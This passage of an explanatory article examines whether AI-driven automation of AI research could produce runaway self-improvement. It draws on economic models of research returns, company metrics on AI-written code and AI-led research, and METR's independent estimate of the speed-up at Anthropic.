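where R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, since doubling the effort makes progress 2^λ times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If A doubles and effort stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β.

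Once AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β). This is the earlier equation for steady and runaway growth, with b = λ − β, so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of AI quality takes a year.

| λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% less time | 5.8 years |
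| 1 | The same time | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 15% more time | 20 years |

AI does all the research in every row, but only the first row is a runaway, where the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that one might not follow if ideas get harder to find or another input runs short.

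### What the returns might be

Nobody can measure λ and β for fully automated research before it exists, so economists estimate them from research done mostly by people. If research effort and training efficiency both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Training is more efficient when a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance.

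Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled every year, which makes the ratio 1, the boundary between a runaway and a slowdown. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, which give very different ratios.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | λ/β if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 |
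| 3-fold | Initial training, earlier estimate | 1 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training, newer estimate | 2.1 |

The growth of effort is uncertain too, because developers don't publish how much they spend running AI agents for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the ratio would be only 0.68.

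People still do much of the research, so effort doesn't yet grow in proportion to AI quality. Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to test the loop in its present state. In past data, each doubling of efficiency came with a rise of about 4.5 points in a model's score on the index. If λ/β is 1, the loop can sustain itself when a 4.5-point rise doubles research effort, which requires effort to grow by about 15% per point.

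Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's researchers have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, which works out to a 9% increase per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken about a twelvefold increase. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

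That conclusion depends on the ratio being close to 1. If it were 2.1, the threshold would be about 7% per point, and the 9% gain would exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI had only doubled researchers' productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, below the threshold for either ratio.

### What could hold the loop back

Research also needs computing power. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI agents produce ten times as many ideas but the company can test only twice as many, most of the ideas will have to wait. Economists have tried to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, but their results are inconclusive.

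Some improvements in algorithms also help only very large models, so a sudden advance might be of little use until the company built more data centres.

Growth could also come in a short spurt. Suppose two steps in training each account for half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, overall efficiency no more than doubles. Progress would look like runaway growth for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other step.

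In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) expresses the condition as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. This number is the strength of the feedback from an improvement divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The number can rise above 1 and later fall back as the good ideas run out.

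In Burtsev's model, the time needed to build a successor also limits the speed of a runaway. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and building a successor takes six months, an extra gain can grow by at most 50% every six months, however much research the company does in the meantime.

Measuring the loop at only one company could miss a runaway across the industry. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at a rival that copies it, and the rival's improvements have the same effects in reverse. Neither company's loop can sustain itself alone, but the combined reproduction number is 1.1, so the loop across both companies can.

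### Code written by AI

The share of code that AI writes is the weakest measure of whether AI is speeding up its own development. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

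Human review of AI-written code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If engineers used to spend 60% of their time writing code and 40% reviewing it, an AI that wrote all the code instantly would make them at most 2.5 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if there were also more code to review. Anthropic also uses Claude to review code, and estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website.

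Some of the extra code is also for work that people would have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic didn't save that time because it would not have assigned anyone to the job.

### Research led by AI

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research as well as code. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, an AI system does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was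 at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It based them on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method.

The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss as a rating error, but it doesn't show how much faster research has become. AI's share of tasks can rise without AI taking over any human work. If AI leads 10 tasks out of 100 and staff then give it 20 clean-up tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, its share rises from 10% to 25%.

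OpenAI made a similar claim the same month in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. OpenAI also made this measurement itself. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

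### Speed on fixed tasks

Results on a fixed task are better evidence, because the goal and scoring stay the same from one model to the next. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

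That gain is large, but it applies to only one step of research. If running the program takes a tenth of a project's time, making the program 52 times as fast shortens the project by less than a tenth.

Anthropic also let agents run a whole project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week closing 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

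A model's ability to choose what to do next in research is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. The best model's answer was judged better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64% itself, which doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers because Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly.

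Outside studies have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of them. In a study by Si and colleagues (2025), AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with those of human researchers. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research, in which the AI systems were weak both at judging which ideas were worth pursuing and at carrying them out.

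### The pace of progress as a whole

The strongest measure is how much AI speeds up its own improvement. Companies often estimate this by asking their staff. The fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic employees in March 2026, and the company believes the true gain was somewhat lower. METR criticised the use of such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, citing its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

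METR's assessment in November relied mainly on test scores. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated the speed-up on well-defined tasks at a factor of about 2, and thought that 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

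*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analyses the benchmarks in other ways, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

The estimated speedup also depends on when the acceleration is assumed to start. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's figures from April, notes that progress appears to speed up 1.86-fold if the acceleration is assumed to start with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it is assumed to start with Opus 4.6. The second figure relies on only a couple of months of new data.

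METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which is a smaller share of total progress. For example, if the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the increase, or 40% of the current pace.

In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. In a simple model where people's work counts for a third of research effort and computing for the rest, a 12-fold gain in productivity increases research effort 2.3-fold.

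Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

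### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In September, Anthropic found that it had not reached this threshold. Its report on Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after METR's assessment that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

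METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range extends well to either side, so the data can't show whether the threshold has been met. People could also disagree about what counts as "sustained". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands relative to the threshold.

METR's new findings weaken one sceptical argument. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. METR's data on unreleased models make that argument harder to maintain for Anthropic, though they don't cover OpenAI. METR also found a larger speed-up than many people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not foreseen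 a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Forecasts of much faster progress are less useful as evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a median of 8%. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The two questions are too different to compare the answers directly, and neither forecast can show that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

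### Why a doubling need not be a runaway

A feedback loop too weak to run away can still make progress much faster. If each improvement leads to another half as large, the improvements add up to twice the first one. The loop then doubles the pace of progress as long as people keep adding staff and computing power, but progress slows if they stop.

A feedback loop of strength k, where k is less than 1, eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − k). The multiplier is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the pace never levels off. Cunningham and colleagues' figures, 9% per point compared with a threshold of 15%, imply that k is a little under 0.6.

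METR's estimate is consistent with a loop of roughly that strength. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year and the computing power used for training four- to fivefold, so each has supplied very roughly half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. A k of two-thirds would eventually triple the rate of algorithmic progress, and a slightly lower k would be enough if AI caused only 80% of the speed-up.

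This doesn't rule out a runaway, because k may be rising as models improve. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. Repeating the assessment in late 2027 would help show whether k is rising. If progress were still about twice as fast as the old pace, k would probably have stayed below 1. If it were four or five times as fast, without faster growth in staff or computing, a runaway would be much more likely.

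### Tools that make better tools

Crowcroft objects that people have always used tools to make better tools, and have done so in computing since the first compilers, debuggers and optimisers. He accepts that AI which improves mainly by coding and optimising itself is "slowly arriving". Cunningham and colleagues also agree that most technologies help to improve themselves in some way. A feedback loop alone therefore does not show that anything unusual is happening.

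Unlike a compiler, an AI agent can look for the next improvement itself. Programmers often use a compiler to compile its own source code. The new copy may run faster, but using it to compile the same code again produces an identical program, because a person has to think of any better way to compile. Anthropic's agents propose and test changes, although people still choose most of the goals.

Chip-design software is a harder case because it searches for better designs, and the resulting chips run the next version of the software faster. But this feedback loop is weak. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, which shows that better tools didn't make up for harder problems. A closed loop would sustain the pace of progress without more people or computing power.

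Taking Claude away from AI researchers would not be a good test. Their research would slow down, but it would almost stop without compilers, which nobody thinks are causing an intelligence explosion.

A better experiment would compare successive generations of AI. A developer could randomly assign similar teams to one of two models that are 4.5 points apart on the Epoch index, and give every team the same computing budget and research problems. If λ/β is 1, the teams with the newer model would have to get twice as much done for the loop to sustain itself. If they got only 25% more done, the gain would be about 5% per point, a third of the gain required. The developer would have to repeat the test with each generation, because both the models and the problems change.

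No developer has published such an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, asking managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. They also ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Outsiders currently depend on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.
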